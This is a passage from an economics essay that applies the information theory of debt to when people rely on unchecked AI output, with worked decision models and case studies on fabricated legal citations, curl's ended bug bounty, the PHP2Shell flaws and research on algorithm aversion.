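Philipp Hildebrand, a former head of Switzerland's central bank, raised a different objection in a comment published with Holmstrom's paper. New European rules let the authorities impose losses on a failing bank's bondholders. Those bondholders sometimes face the same kind of risk as shareholders, so it is rational for them to want more information. In Holmstrom's terms, the rules have moved their debt closer to the bend in the payoff line. An overnight lender with good collateral is in a different position, so the two arguments don't conflict as long as they apply to different debts.

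Investors who can't leave quickly have a particularly strong reason to want facts. In September 2025, the American car lender Tricolor and the auto-parts maker First Brands went bankrupt amid allegations that they had used the same assets to raise money more than once. Their failures drew attention to private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks, although banks were among Tricolor's main lenders. Many private credit funds hold investors' money for years, and others often cap withdrawals at 5 percent of the fund's assets each quarter. An investor who starts to doubt the loans may have to wait months to get out, whereas a holder of overnight ABCP in August 2007 could get out the next morning. Suspicion can still make it harder for these funds to raise new money, but they don't have to replace most of their funding within weeks.

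The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig proposed in 2013 that shareholders should provide much more of banks' funding, around 20 to 30 percent of assets. Holmstrom replies that this would make bank debt safer but also leave less of it. If a bank with $100 of assets raised its shareholders' part from $5 to $25, it would issue $75 of debt instead of $95, and Holmstrom is not sure how to compare the smaller, safer amount with the larger one. The extra $20 of debt is of doubtful value in a crisis, because a $10 loss on the assets would exceed the shareholders' $5 and give lenders good reason to scrutinize the bank. If shareholders had provided $25, lenders could ignore the same loss.

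Holmstrom also recommends higher capital requirements, together with regular stress tests, so the disagreement is mostly about how much capital to require and how much to publish. In this arrangement, supervisors examine the banks so that lenders don't have to, which depends on supervisors doing the job well. Before 2007, most supervisors let banks hold little or no capital against their guarantees to ABCP programs.

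Holmstrom suggests being open about stress tests in good times, when a risky bank can face the consequences of its risks without starting a panic, and less open in bad times. But if supervisors publish results every year and then stop, investors will conclude that the results are bad without knowing which banks are in trouble. The clearing houses could safely stop publishing because they took joint responsibility for their members' debts at the same time.

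## When leaving AI output unchecked is rational, and what could reverse it

Many people use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini to write text, code and analysis, and often act on the output without checking it. This can be as sensible as buying highly rated debt without studying the mortgages behind it, because checking takes time and usually finds nothing wrong. But in August 2007, lenders who had sensibly asked no questions pulled back within weeks from good and bad asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) programs alike. AI users might just as suddenly start rejecting all AI output, good or bad.

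Nobody appears to have applied the information theory of debt to this possibility. The closest work borrows other ideas from economics. Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026) draws on Hyman Minsky's argument that calm periods lead borrowers to take on too much debt. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) treats AI systems as a possible "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the theory of bank runs, but with AI systems as the depositors. The bank failed in 77 percent of its basic simulations, although it would have survived if every depositor had stayed.

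### A rule for checking

The rule below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Let B be what a person gains by using AI for a task instead of doing the work without it. The person believes that the output contains a harmful error with probability q, and acting on an error costs L. A check costs c and catches a share d of the errors, which the person then corrects at no further cost. The average gain is

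- B − qL from using the output unchecked,
- B − c − q(1 − d)L from checking it first,
- 0 from not using AI.

Suppose B is $60, L is $2,000 and d is 0.8. The table gives the average gain per task.

| Believed error rate | Unchecked use | Checked use, if a check costs $40 | Checked use, if a check costs $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 | $16 | −$4 |
| 2% | $20 | $12 | −$8 |
| 3% | $0 | $8 | −$12 |
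| 4% | −$20 | $4 | −$16 |
| 6% | −$60 | −$4 | −$24 |

If a check costs $40, the best choice is to use AI output unchecked when the error rate is below 2.5 percent, to check it between 2.5 and 5 percent, and not to use AI above 5 percent. If a check costs $60, checking uses up the whole benefit of using AI, so it is never the best choice. The user then goes straight from unchecked use to no use at an error rate of 3 percent.

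That jump occurs when c is greater than dB, which is $48 here. While unchecked use is worthwhile, a check is worth the average loss it prevents, qdL, which rises with the error rate. Once unchecked use no longer pays, a check is worth only the gain it makes possible from using AI, B − q(1 − d)L, which falls with the error rate. The value of a check therefore peaks at dB, where unchecked use just breaks even (q = B/L). If a check costs more than that, no error rate makes it worthwhile. Information about a security is likewise most valuable when the security's price equals its expected value.

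Assuming that errors are free to correct slightly overstates the value of checking. If fixing an error also used up the $60 benefit, the middle range would run from about 2.6 to 4.5 percent.

The closest published model is in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). In it, a worker decides how much of a task to hand to AI and how carefully to check the result, and redoes the work if a check finds an error. Depending on the worker's skills, the best choice is to work by hand, to use AI unchecked, or to use AI and check it. Each extra bit of work handed over brings the same gain or loss, so the worker hands over everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in skill can change the choice.

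In the paper's formulas, only the decision to use AI jumps in this way. A worker who begins checking puts in very little effort at first and increases it gradually. In the $40 example, checking starts abruptly because the user can buy only a complete check. Someone who could skim the output for $5 would probably start doing so well before the error rate reached 2.5 percent.

### What a check costs

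How close real users are to a direct jump depends on how much effort a check takes relative to the benefit, and on how many errors it catches. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89 percent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

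Scientists don't seem to check all the AI output they receive. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The messages would not show checks that scientists made elsewhere, such as rerunning a calculation.

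The two studies together roughly imply that if a scientist checks a third of all outputs and spends a quarter of the saved time doing it, each check takes about three quarters of the time an average output saves. That is not far below the 80 percent at which the middle range disappears in the example. But the studies covered different people, and scientists may mostly check the outputs that save them the most time, so the true ratio could be much lower.

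Less is known about what share of errors a check catches, and it may be small. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7 percent of cases, and the AI did in 36.8 percent. With the AI's output, the clinician was a third faster but matched them fully in only 39.5 percent. In the model's terms, the clinician spent most of the time checking and caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. If d were 0.09, a check would never be worth more than 9 percent of the benefit, or $5.40 in the example. One clinician can't establish a general rate, and Huang and colleagues don't present the exercise as a test of their model.

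Checking is also far harder in some subjects than in others. Codreanu told Hall that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but that checking a predicted protein function requires building the protein and testing it in a living system. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a genetics task that AI models could almost never solve, although several could tell valid answers from invalid ones. When checking answers about networks of electrical resistors, by contrast, models made systematic errors even after long calculations.

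*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of checking as the expert's wage times the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the expert's stock of experience. By this formula, a corporate strategy that takes five years to prove itself costs 60 times as much to check as a plan that takes a month, if the same expert checks both. The paper calls checking "shaky" where the ability to produce something has outpaced the ability to check it, and one of its examples is the CDOs that banks sold before 2008.

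AI systems can do some of the checking, but that also costs money. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested checks on coding agents, which are AI systems that write software in many steps. When an agent checked each of its own steps, the total cost was 3.0 to 3.9 times the cost without checks. With a smaller model as the checker, it was 2.1 to 2.3 times. Checking only 15 percent of the steps would break even if it shortened the agent's work by 22 percent, or by 10 percent with a checker that added no outside fees. The largest reductions in the tests were 17 and 19 percent, so only the checker without outside fees had much chance of breaking even.

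*Sherlock* (2025) found that checking one output once could multiply the cost by up to 53 and the waiting time by up to 29. Even at the highest multiple, an answer that cost 10 cents to generate would cost only about $5 with the check included. That is little compared with the cost of an hour of an expert's time, if the check catches the errors that matter.

When checks are expensive, cheaper AI output adds few reliable results. *NOVA* (2026) derives this for scientific discovery. If generating an idea costs $1 and testing it costs $99, making ideas free would let a laboratory test only about 1 percent more of them on the same budget. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 44 percent of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

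### When someone else pays for the error

The rule assumes that the user bears the whole loss, but often much of it falls on others. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that people who pass on unchecked AI output leave judges, teachers, clients and colleagues to check, correct or reject it. The paper builds on technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts that someone will have to fix later, not on financial debt.

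Suppose an error still costs $2,000, but the user pays only $500 of it and a client pays the rest. If a check costs $40, the user does best to skip checking until the error rate reaches 10 percent, although checking would be worthwhile for the user and client combined once the rate reaches 2.5 percent.

A change in who pays for errors could cause a sudden switch without any news about AI. At an error rate of 6 percent, a user who pays $500 for each error gains $30 a task from unchecked use. If a court or an insurer makes the user responsible for the full $2,000, unchecked use loses $60 a task and even checked use loses $4. The user goes from relying on unchecked output to not using AI for the task at all, and so does everyone else with similar work under the same court or insurer.

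Catalini and colleagues expect liability to have a milder effect, by giving firms a reason to spend more on checks. In the example, this depends on when the change comes. If the same change came when the error rate was 4 percent, the user would keep using AI and start checking it.

### What could make many users switch together

Calm periods can hide how high the error rate is. In Meng's model, users lower their estimate of the risk after every period without a failure and then rely on AI more, while the true risk grows. This result assumes that users judge the risk only by counting past failures. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how the risk builds up would not necessarily become more confident.

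A single failure should hardly matter to someone with a long record to go by. A user who has seen 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and then sees another would still put the error rate at about 2 percent. But one failure can matter a great deal if it suggests a fault that affects many outputs.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault that makes it wrong 20 percent of the time on some type of task, rather than 1 percent. The user therefore expects an error rate of just under 2 percent, so unchecked use is best. Then the user learns that an output was wrong. An error is 20 times as likely with the fault as without it, so the chance of a fault rises to 51 percent and the expected error rate to about 11 percent. The user stops using AI for these tasks, skipping the middle range of error rates where checking is best, even if a check costs only $40.

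A news report of an error would justify the same reaction only if it revealed a cause that other people's tasks share, such as a defective update or a type of question on which the model regularly fails. Everyone who uses that model for such tasks would then have the same reason to stop on the same day. A report of a single error is not enough, because among millions of users someone will always encounter one, even if the error rate is only 1 percent.

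Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this shared danger in finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that when many AI agents run on one underlying model and affect one another, the main concern shifts from the failure of any single agent to the risk to the whole group. A bank can examine its own use of a model carefully and still be exposed to a fault that appears everywhere at once. They study the harm the agents may do, not whether people keep trusting them, but the same shared fault could cause both harm and a loss of trust.

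A shortage of people who can check AI output would make a switch away from unchecked use more abrupt. Suppose bad news raises the believed error rate to 3.5 percent. If checks stayed at $40, using AI with a check would still be $6 a task better than not using AI. But if everyone wants checks at once and there are only enough experts for a quarter of the tasks, users will bid the price up to $46, where checked use is no better than no use. The other three quarters of the tasks will then be done without AI, though any one of those users would have kept using it if the others hadn't wanted checks too.

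If the news is milder and the error rate is 2.7 percent, users would also like to check, but using the output unchecked is still worthwhile. Once the price of a check reaches about $43, users who can't get one do as well as those who buy one. A shortage of checkers therefore drives people away from AI only when the error rate is above 3 percent. Below that, it keeps them relying on unchecked output.

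Catalini and colleagues expect experienced checkers to become scarcer, because AI is taking over the routine work through which junior staff have traditionally become experts. They also expect experts to go where mistakes are most serious, such as medicine and finance, which would leave fewer for everyone else.

### What would spread the switch out

The jump at 3 percent applies to users whose benefits and losses are all the same. Suppose that checks are too expensive to be worthwhile and each task still brings $60, but the loss from an error is spread evenly between $500 and $3,500 across tasks. Users then stop using AI for any task where an error would lose them more than $60/q.

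| Believed error rate | Largest loss at which unchecked use still pays | Share of tasks still done with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $4,000 | 100% |
| 2% | $3,000 | 83% |
| 3% | $2,000 | 50% |
| 4% | $1,500 | 33% |
| 6% | $1,000 | 17% |

The average loss is still $2,000, but use now declines over a wide range of error rates. The loan limit γ/q also shrinks gradually. A user can keep using AI for a first draft and stop using it for the final contract.

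Differences in skill have a similar effect. In Huang and colleagues' main example, a person succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, but AI saves the effort of doing the work. Suppose some workers check so badly that they never do it, and their efficiency at working by hand is spread evenly from zero to the maximum. By the paper's formulas, 72 percent of these workers use AI. If they all came to believe that the AI succeeds only 60 percent of the time, that share would fall to 58 percent. AI use therefore falls gradually across the group, even though each worker who stops using it stops completely. Huang and colleagues also find that even a single worker's use changes gradually if relying on AI for more of the work gets increasingly awkward.

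When checks are cheap, there is a range of error rates at which checking AI output is better than either trusting it unchecked or giving up on it. *LLM verification* (2025) recommends asking the AI for a list of separate checks along with the answer. A reader can confirm that the citations in a legal memo are accurate without redoing the legal analysis, or go through a tax return one rule at a time. If a $10 check of the citations caught half the harmful errors in a memo, it would be worthwhile once the error rate reached 1 percent, and the user could keep using AI until the rate reached 5 percent. A complete check that cost $40 and caught 80 percent would not raise that limit. But a memo with accurate citations can still misread the law, and a citation check would not catch that error.

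Checking also takes some users more time and money than others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that it takes more of both where internet connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive, and the best sources are behind paywalls. After the same bad news, a lawyer with a good research library might start checking, while someone without one might stop using AI or keep using it without checking.

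It also helps to have separate evidence for each kind of task. A programmer whose AI-written code has passed thousands of tests has little reason to reject it because another user's medical summary was wrong. Someone who has never checked anything has no such record and must rely on general news about AI. Relying on unchecked output therefore makes users more likely to distrust all of it later, because they can't tell which outputs were good.

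### An AI user and an overnight lender

An overnight lender can lose money because other lenders leave, but an AI user usually doesn't face this risk. A correct translation stays correct even if half the other users leave. The number of people using AI affects the decision rule only when checkers are scarce, because it then changes the cost of a check.

An AI user also has more to lose by quitting than an ABCP lender did. A lender who left the market in August 2007 gave up only a little interest, while a scientist who stopped using AI would lose the seven hours a week it saves. That is a good reason to look for an easier way to check the output before giving up AI.

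Meng predicts that people may use more AI after a failure. In Meng's model, long reliance weakens people's skills, and if they still have to meet the same targets, they use more AI to repair the AI's mistakes. In the decision rule, weaker skills raise B because working without AI gets harder. If B rises from $60 to $100, a $60 check becomes worthwhile, and users stay until the error rate reaches 10 percent rather than 3 percent. But people who have lost skill may also catch fewer errors. If d falls to 0.5 at the same time, the middle range disappears again and users leave all at once at 5 percent. Meng offers no data on which effect is stronger.

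Adverse selection is also mostly absent. Unlike a lender who privately picks out the good collateral, a person who checks AI output before using it does not gain at others' expense. Publishing the result spares others from repeating the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, which every reader and reviewer has to verify again. The argument for keeping lenders equally ignorant therefore does not apply to AI users.

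Adverse selection returns when people sell AI-assisted work to clients who can't tell whether anyone checked it. Suppose a client values a checked report at $100 and an unchecked one at $50. If half the reports are checked, the client will pay about $75 for one. Consultants who spend $80 to produce a checked report then leave the market, and the price falls toward $50. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could happen in the market for AI agents' work, and they expect buyers to pay extra for credible evidence of how the seller produced the work.

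Users may also have to guess what other people will accept. Suppose the error rate is only 1 percent, so unchecked use gains the user $40 if the client accepts the work. If the client refuses it because AI helped to produce it, redoing the job costs the user $100. Using AI stops being worthwhile once the chance of refusal exceeds about 29 percent, even if the AI is as reliable as ever. The client may refuse because an insurer might not cover the work, and the insurer may refuse because a court might not accept it. Each can have a good reason to refuse without thinking the output is wrong, much as a lender may leave a sound program because others are leaving.

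The connection is most direct when a bank itself relies on AI. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) suggests that a widely publicized failure at an AI supplier could cause a run on any bank known to depend on it. The depositors are ordinary lenders, so each would have to worry that the others might withdraw, whatever the bank's staff thought of the AI. The paper models this only indirectly and leaves a proper treatment to later work.

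### When checks get cheaper

Cheaper checks would make a firm less likely to go straight from not checking AI output to not using it, but they can also bring old errors to light. Suppose a firm believes its AI output has an error rate of 2 percent, so that a check is worth $32. It doesn't check when a check costs $60. If the price falls to $20, it starts checking and may also go back over 10,000 outputs it has already used. If it does, and it was right about the error rate, it will soon find about 160 errors, and an outsider could easily think the AI had suddenly got worse.

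If the true error rate was 8 percent, the firm will find about 640 errors. At the old price of checking, learning this would have made it stop using AI. With checks at $20, using AI and checking the output still gains the firm $8 a task, so it can continue. But it still faces any losses from the old outputs, and clients who hear about hundreds of errors at once may leave before they learn how the firm works now.

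AI checkers could make checking very cheap, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Suppose an AI check costs $5 and the user thinks it catches 80 percent of errors. At an error rate of 6 percent, the user expects to gain $31 a task. If half of the errors the checker should have caught come from a shared blind spot, it catches only 40 percent, and the user loses $17 a task. That is still much less than the $60 the user would lose without the check, but because the user overestimates the checker, they keep using AI when it would be better to stop. If the blind spot becomes public, users have to revise their opinion of the AI and the checker at the same time.

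Better AI can also reduce checking. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, a check in the example is worth only $8. Huang and colleagues find that when a system becomes more accurate, workers who are fast at doing the task themselves but bad at checking may hand everything over to it, and the quality of their work can then fall. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay credited partly to AI tools, Stein calls skipping checks "an efficient response to cognitive cost" and warns that people learn to stop looking when systems are reliable. A fault that appears later could then spread widely before anyone notices.

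Random checks offer some protection at a low price. Someone who checks one output in 20 at $40 each spends an average of $2 per output. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, this prevents only about 40 cents of losses per output, less than the checks cost. But if the error rate rose to 10 percent, the chance that the checks would find no errors in 1,000 outputs would be only about 1.5 percent. The warning would be useful to everyone who relies on the same model, while the person who did the checking would bear the whole cost. As with the drilling in *Collateral Crises*, private users are therefore likely to check too little.

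## How institutions reacted when unchecked work failed

Court decisions are one of the best public records of what happens after people rely on AI output without checking it. Typically, someone files a brief written with an AI system's help, and the judge or the other side looks up the cases it cites and finds that some of them don't exist.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. The best known is Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what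 they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

On June 22, 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending the fake cases after others had questioned them. The ruling did not restrict other lawyers' use of AI.

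Other courts that year also dealt with individual filings. Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a submission that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. A court in Maine dismissed a complaint from a person without a lawyer and ordered them to pay legal costs. In Western Australia, an appeal court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, possibly with help from AI. It dismissed his appeal for lack of merit but did not fine him.

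The publicity around the New York case did not stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled predicting in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, and called that assumption naive.

The table shows how the database has grown. The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin's own page, and the last from the software vendor Vaquill.

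| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases on the latest list, or about two thirds. The database grew faster in early 2026 than in the second half of 2025, but growth then leveled off at about five cases a day.

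These figures don't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful. Charlotin lists a case only if a court discusses the use of AI, and usually only if the court finds or implies that someone relied on invented material, so the list omits fake citations that nobody looked up. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. eDiscovery Today considered whether people had just got better at finding cases, and argued that they should then also have found many more from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers may now look up citations that they would once have trusted, which would add mostly recent cases.

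Courts are better placed to catch errors than most people who receive AI-assisted work, because the other side in a lawsuit gains by finding them. Looking up a case also takes little effort. Under the decision rule in the previous section, people should start checking AI output rather than stop using it when checking is easy, and courts have mostly asked lawyers to do this.

One state in the American South has changed its court rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). As the library describes it, the rule applies to filings in general, including those by lawyers who never use AI. It adds little work for them, since a careful lawyer reads the cases anyway, and it makes it harder for a lawyer who skips the check to blame the software.

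Checking that a case exists catches only some errors. For the Mata filings, Charlotin counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven cases that the lawyers misrepresented. That check would have missed the seven misrepresented cases.

Lawyers who buy a specialized research tool still have to check its answers. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of real documents before answering. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in the library, found errors of this kind in 17 to 33 percent of answers from leading legal tools. Newer tools may do better. But even if the error rate were 1.7 percent, a tenth of the study's lower figure, a $5,000 fine for every error would average $85 per answer, which is more than a few minutes of most lawyers' time costs.

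Checking citations is also getting easier. Charlotin has built an automated tool that looks for invented ones. Lawyers can run such a tool on their own drafts and on their opponents' filings. If someone ran it on years of old filings, the number of known cases might jump even if lawyers had recently become more careful.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

A judge can fine a lawyer by name, but a software project has much less power over strangers who send it reports over the internet. Curl is a free, widely used program for transferring files, and anyone can inspect its code. In April 2019, the project began paying people who found security flaws in it, through a bug bounty run on HackerOne, a company that handles such reports.

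Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bug bounty program had attracted skilled researchers and made curl better. It had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. But on January 26, 2026, he announced that it would end five days later, to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

The trouble had started earlier. Stenberg told The Stack, a technology news site, that an overwhelming number of low-quality reports in recent months was putting bug bounties at risk. Many came from people who had let AI write a report and had not checked whether the flaw was real. The burden fell on curl's team, which did not rely on unchecked output itself but had to do the checking that the senders had skipped.

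The rewards, which averaged about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, made this worse. Suppose that finding a possible flaw and writing a report by hand takes a day's work worth $400. The work pays off only if the sender has at least about a one in three chance of being right. If AI can produce a plausible report for $5 worth of effort, sending it pays off even if only one report in 230 describes a real flaw. If one in 200 does, senders still profit, but a team that takes an hour to examine each report spends 200 hours for every flaw it confirms. The $400 and $5 figures are invented, but any large fall in the cost of writing a report will have this effect.

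Once the reward is zero, the $5 report no longer makes money, however often it is right. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which says the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith. The project also stopped helping researchers get rewards from anyone else for flaws in curl.

Curl came closer to wholesale distrust than any of the other institutions, but it did not ban AI-written reports. The notice says that the project still values valid reports, and it does not distinguish between human-written and AI-written ones. A ban would have been hard to enforce and would have kept out good reports, since AI can also find real flaws. Curl instead stopped paying everyone, so even the skilled researchers Stenberg had praised lost the reward because other people had sent bad reports.

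Ending the bounty may still have partly separated good reports from bad ones. A company that depends on curl has reason to report a real flaw even without being paid, but people who send guesses in the hope of a reward no longer have a reason to. The drawback is that some professional bug hunters may now work on software that still has a bounty, and nobody can count the flaws they would have found in curl.

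Curl soon returned to HackerOne, which it had left when the bounty ended, but it did not bring back the bounty. According to the website CoClaw, it returned in February because it still needed a private way to receive reports from serious researchers.

*AI Debt*, described in the previous section, recommends protecting people who receive unchecked AI output and setting rules for those who produce it. Its suggestions include automated citation tests and rights for recipients. As a recipient, curl's team could not make strangers check their work, but it could stop rewarding them for submitting it.

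### The PHP flaws

Nine months later, AI-assisted bug hunting had a very different result. The programming language PHP runs on about 70 percent of websites, but few of their owners have ever examined its code. In this case, the unchecked work was mostly human, and AI checked it.

The PHP flaws were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers noticed the bugs in 2024 but found no way to use them in an attack, so nobody fixed them. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. Leaving it alone was understandable for a team that small with many other bugs to fix.

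AI then made it much easier to find out what the bugs could do. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif turned the old bugs into working attacks that could let an intruder run code on a server without a password. They used restricted OpenAI models, which an OpenAI program makes available to open-source projects. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, quotes the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, as saying that the researchers of 2024 had been right to worry but lacked the skill to prove it without AI.

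Calif's findings were also far easier to check than the reports that had swamped curl. Calif had a working attack, and OpenAI, the security company Wiz and others verified the flaws before the public heard about them. The senders had done most of the checking, so the recipients could act without spending days on false alarms.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, then spent months secretly getting repairs to the largest web hosts. It planned to publish the updates for everyone else on October 21. In the meantime, a few insiders knew how to break into most of the web, while most site owners did not know there was a problem. The secrecy protected people only as long as no attacker learned of the flaw.

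Accounts differ on how well the secret was kept. Krazit writes that the process broke down just before the end, and Tredger writes that details reportedly leaked early. Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely worked. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, and that Amazon traced the first probing to four days before it. An earlier article, *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), reported OpenAI's view that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's finding casts some doubt on that, although the early attackers may have stolen the details instead of finding the flaws themselves.

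### A day of precaution

Many organizations shut their sites before anyone had shown that attackers could get in. The Taiwanese firm Alion (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* that cybersecurity agencies in several countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, advised organizations that could not install the updates immediately to consider disconnecting. Websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity center went offline on October 21. McElroy (2026) reports in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that the British government ordered dozens of official sites to close. The BBC limited access to its own sites, and banks and airlines in Japan took services offline.

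The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, briefly closed several systems until it could repair them safely, and some readers temporarily lost access to parts of the encyclopedia. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports that the foundation's status page marked the maintenance as complete at 00:30 UTC on October 22.

The reaction covered a whole class of software, but it was less indiscriminate than the withdrawal from asset-backed commercial paper in August 2007, when lenders could not tell which programs held bad mortgages. In October 2026, a site owner could find out which version of PHP a server was running, and so whether it still had the flaws, but nobody knew how soon attackers would learn to use them. The owner could also install an update and reopen, while a lender in 2007 had no way to repair a doubtful commercial paper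 program.

Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts to break in during the first 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. But the security researcher Matt Suiche said his team had built a working attack in less than a day.

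By the afternoon of October 26, there were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organization, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had seen attackers take control of decoy servers 35 times, but he had deliberately set up those servers to make the attack easier. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

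Ferreira's headline on November 4 described an exploit that "ravages servers". On November 23, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw could reopen the same route into a server. Even so, in December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

The lack of known break-ins by late October is weak evidence that closing the sites was a mistake. Suppose a day offline costs an organization $10,000 and a break-in would cost it $2 million. Closing for a day makes sense if the chance of a break-in that day is above half a percent. On October 21, with attacks already under way and official agencies expecting more, many owners of unrepaired sites could reasonably have put the chance higher. The closures and early repairs may also have prevented some break-ins. Whittaker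 credits the early repairs, but also luck, because the flaws turned out to be hard to exploit.

Organizations may not be able to respond this way to every discovery. Whittaker points out that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors. Curl's team struggled with reports that were mostly wrong, but accurate reports also take time because someone has to write and test each fix. If AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, site owners will more often have to choose between closing a site and running software they know is unsafe.

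## How people's trust changes after an AI error

The organizations that took their PHP sites offline were reacting to a public warning, but most people learn about AI's mistakes one at a time, as they use it. Psychologists began studying how people react to machine errors long before chatbots existed.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the right answers, some made their own forecasts and saw how those compared, some did both, and some did neither. They all then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

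The model was the better choice in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and almost twice as large in forecasts about the states. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though most of those who had also made their own forecasts had seen the model do better. The paper's test statistics imply that seeing both sets of forecasts reduced the share who chose the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first study (361 participants) and by about 15 points in the largest (1,036 participants). People who saw their own, larger errors were not much less willing to bet on themselves.

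The loss of confidence in the model was partly justified. In the largest study, people who had seen none of the model's forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could manage about 6. People who had seen ten of its forecasts expected about 15. The mistake was to bet on a worse forecaster, and many people avoided it. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, 55 percent of those who had seen it err still bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

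In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference. People gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. This is compatible with the 2015 result, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw its errors. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. Participants in the 2015 studies had to accept all the forecasts or none. Someone who finds a mistake in a chatbot's draft can usually correct it and keep the rest.

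### Step by step, with feedback

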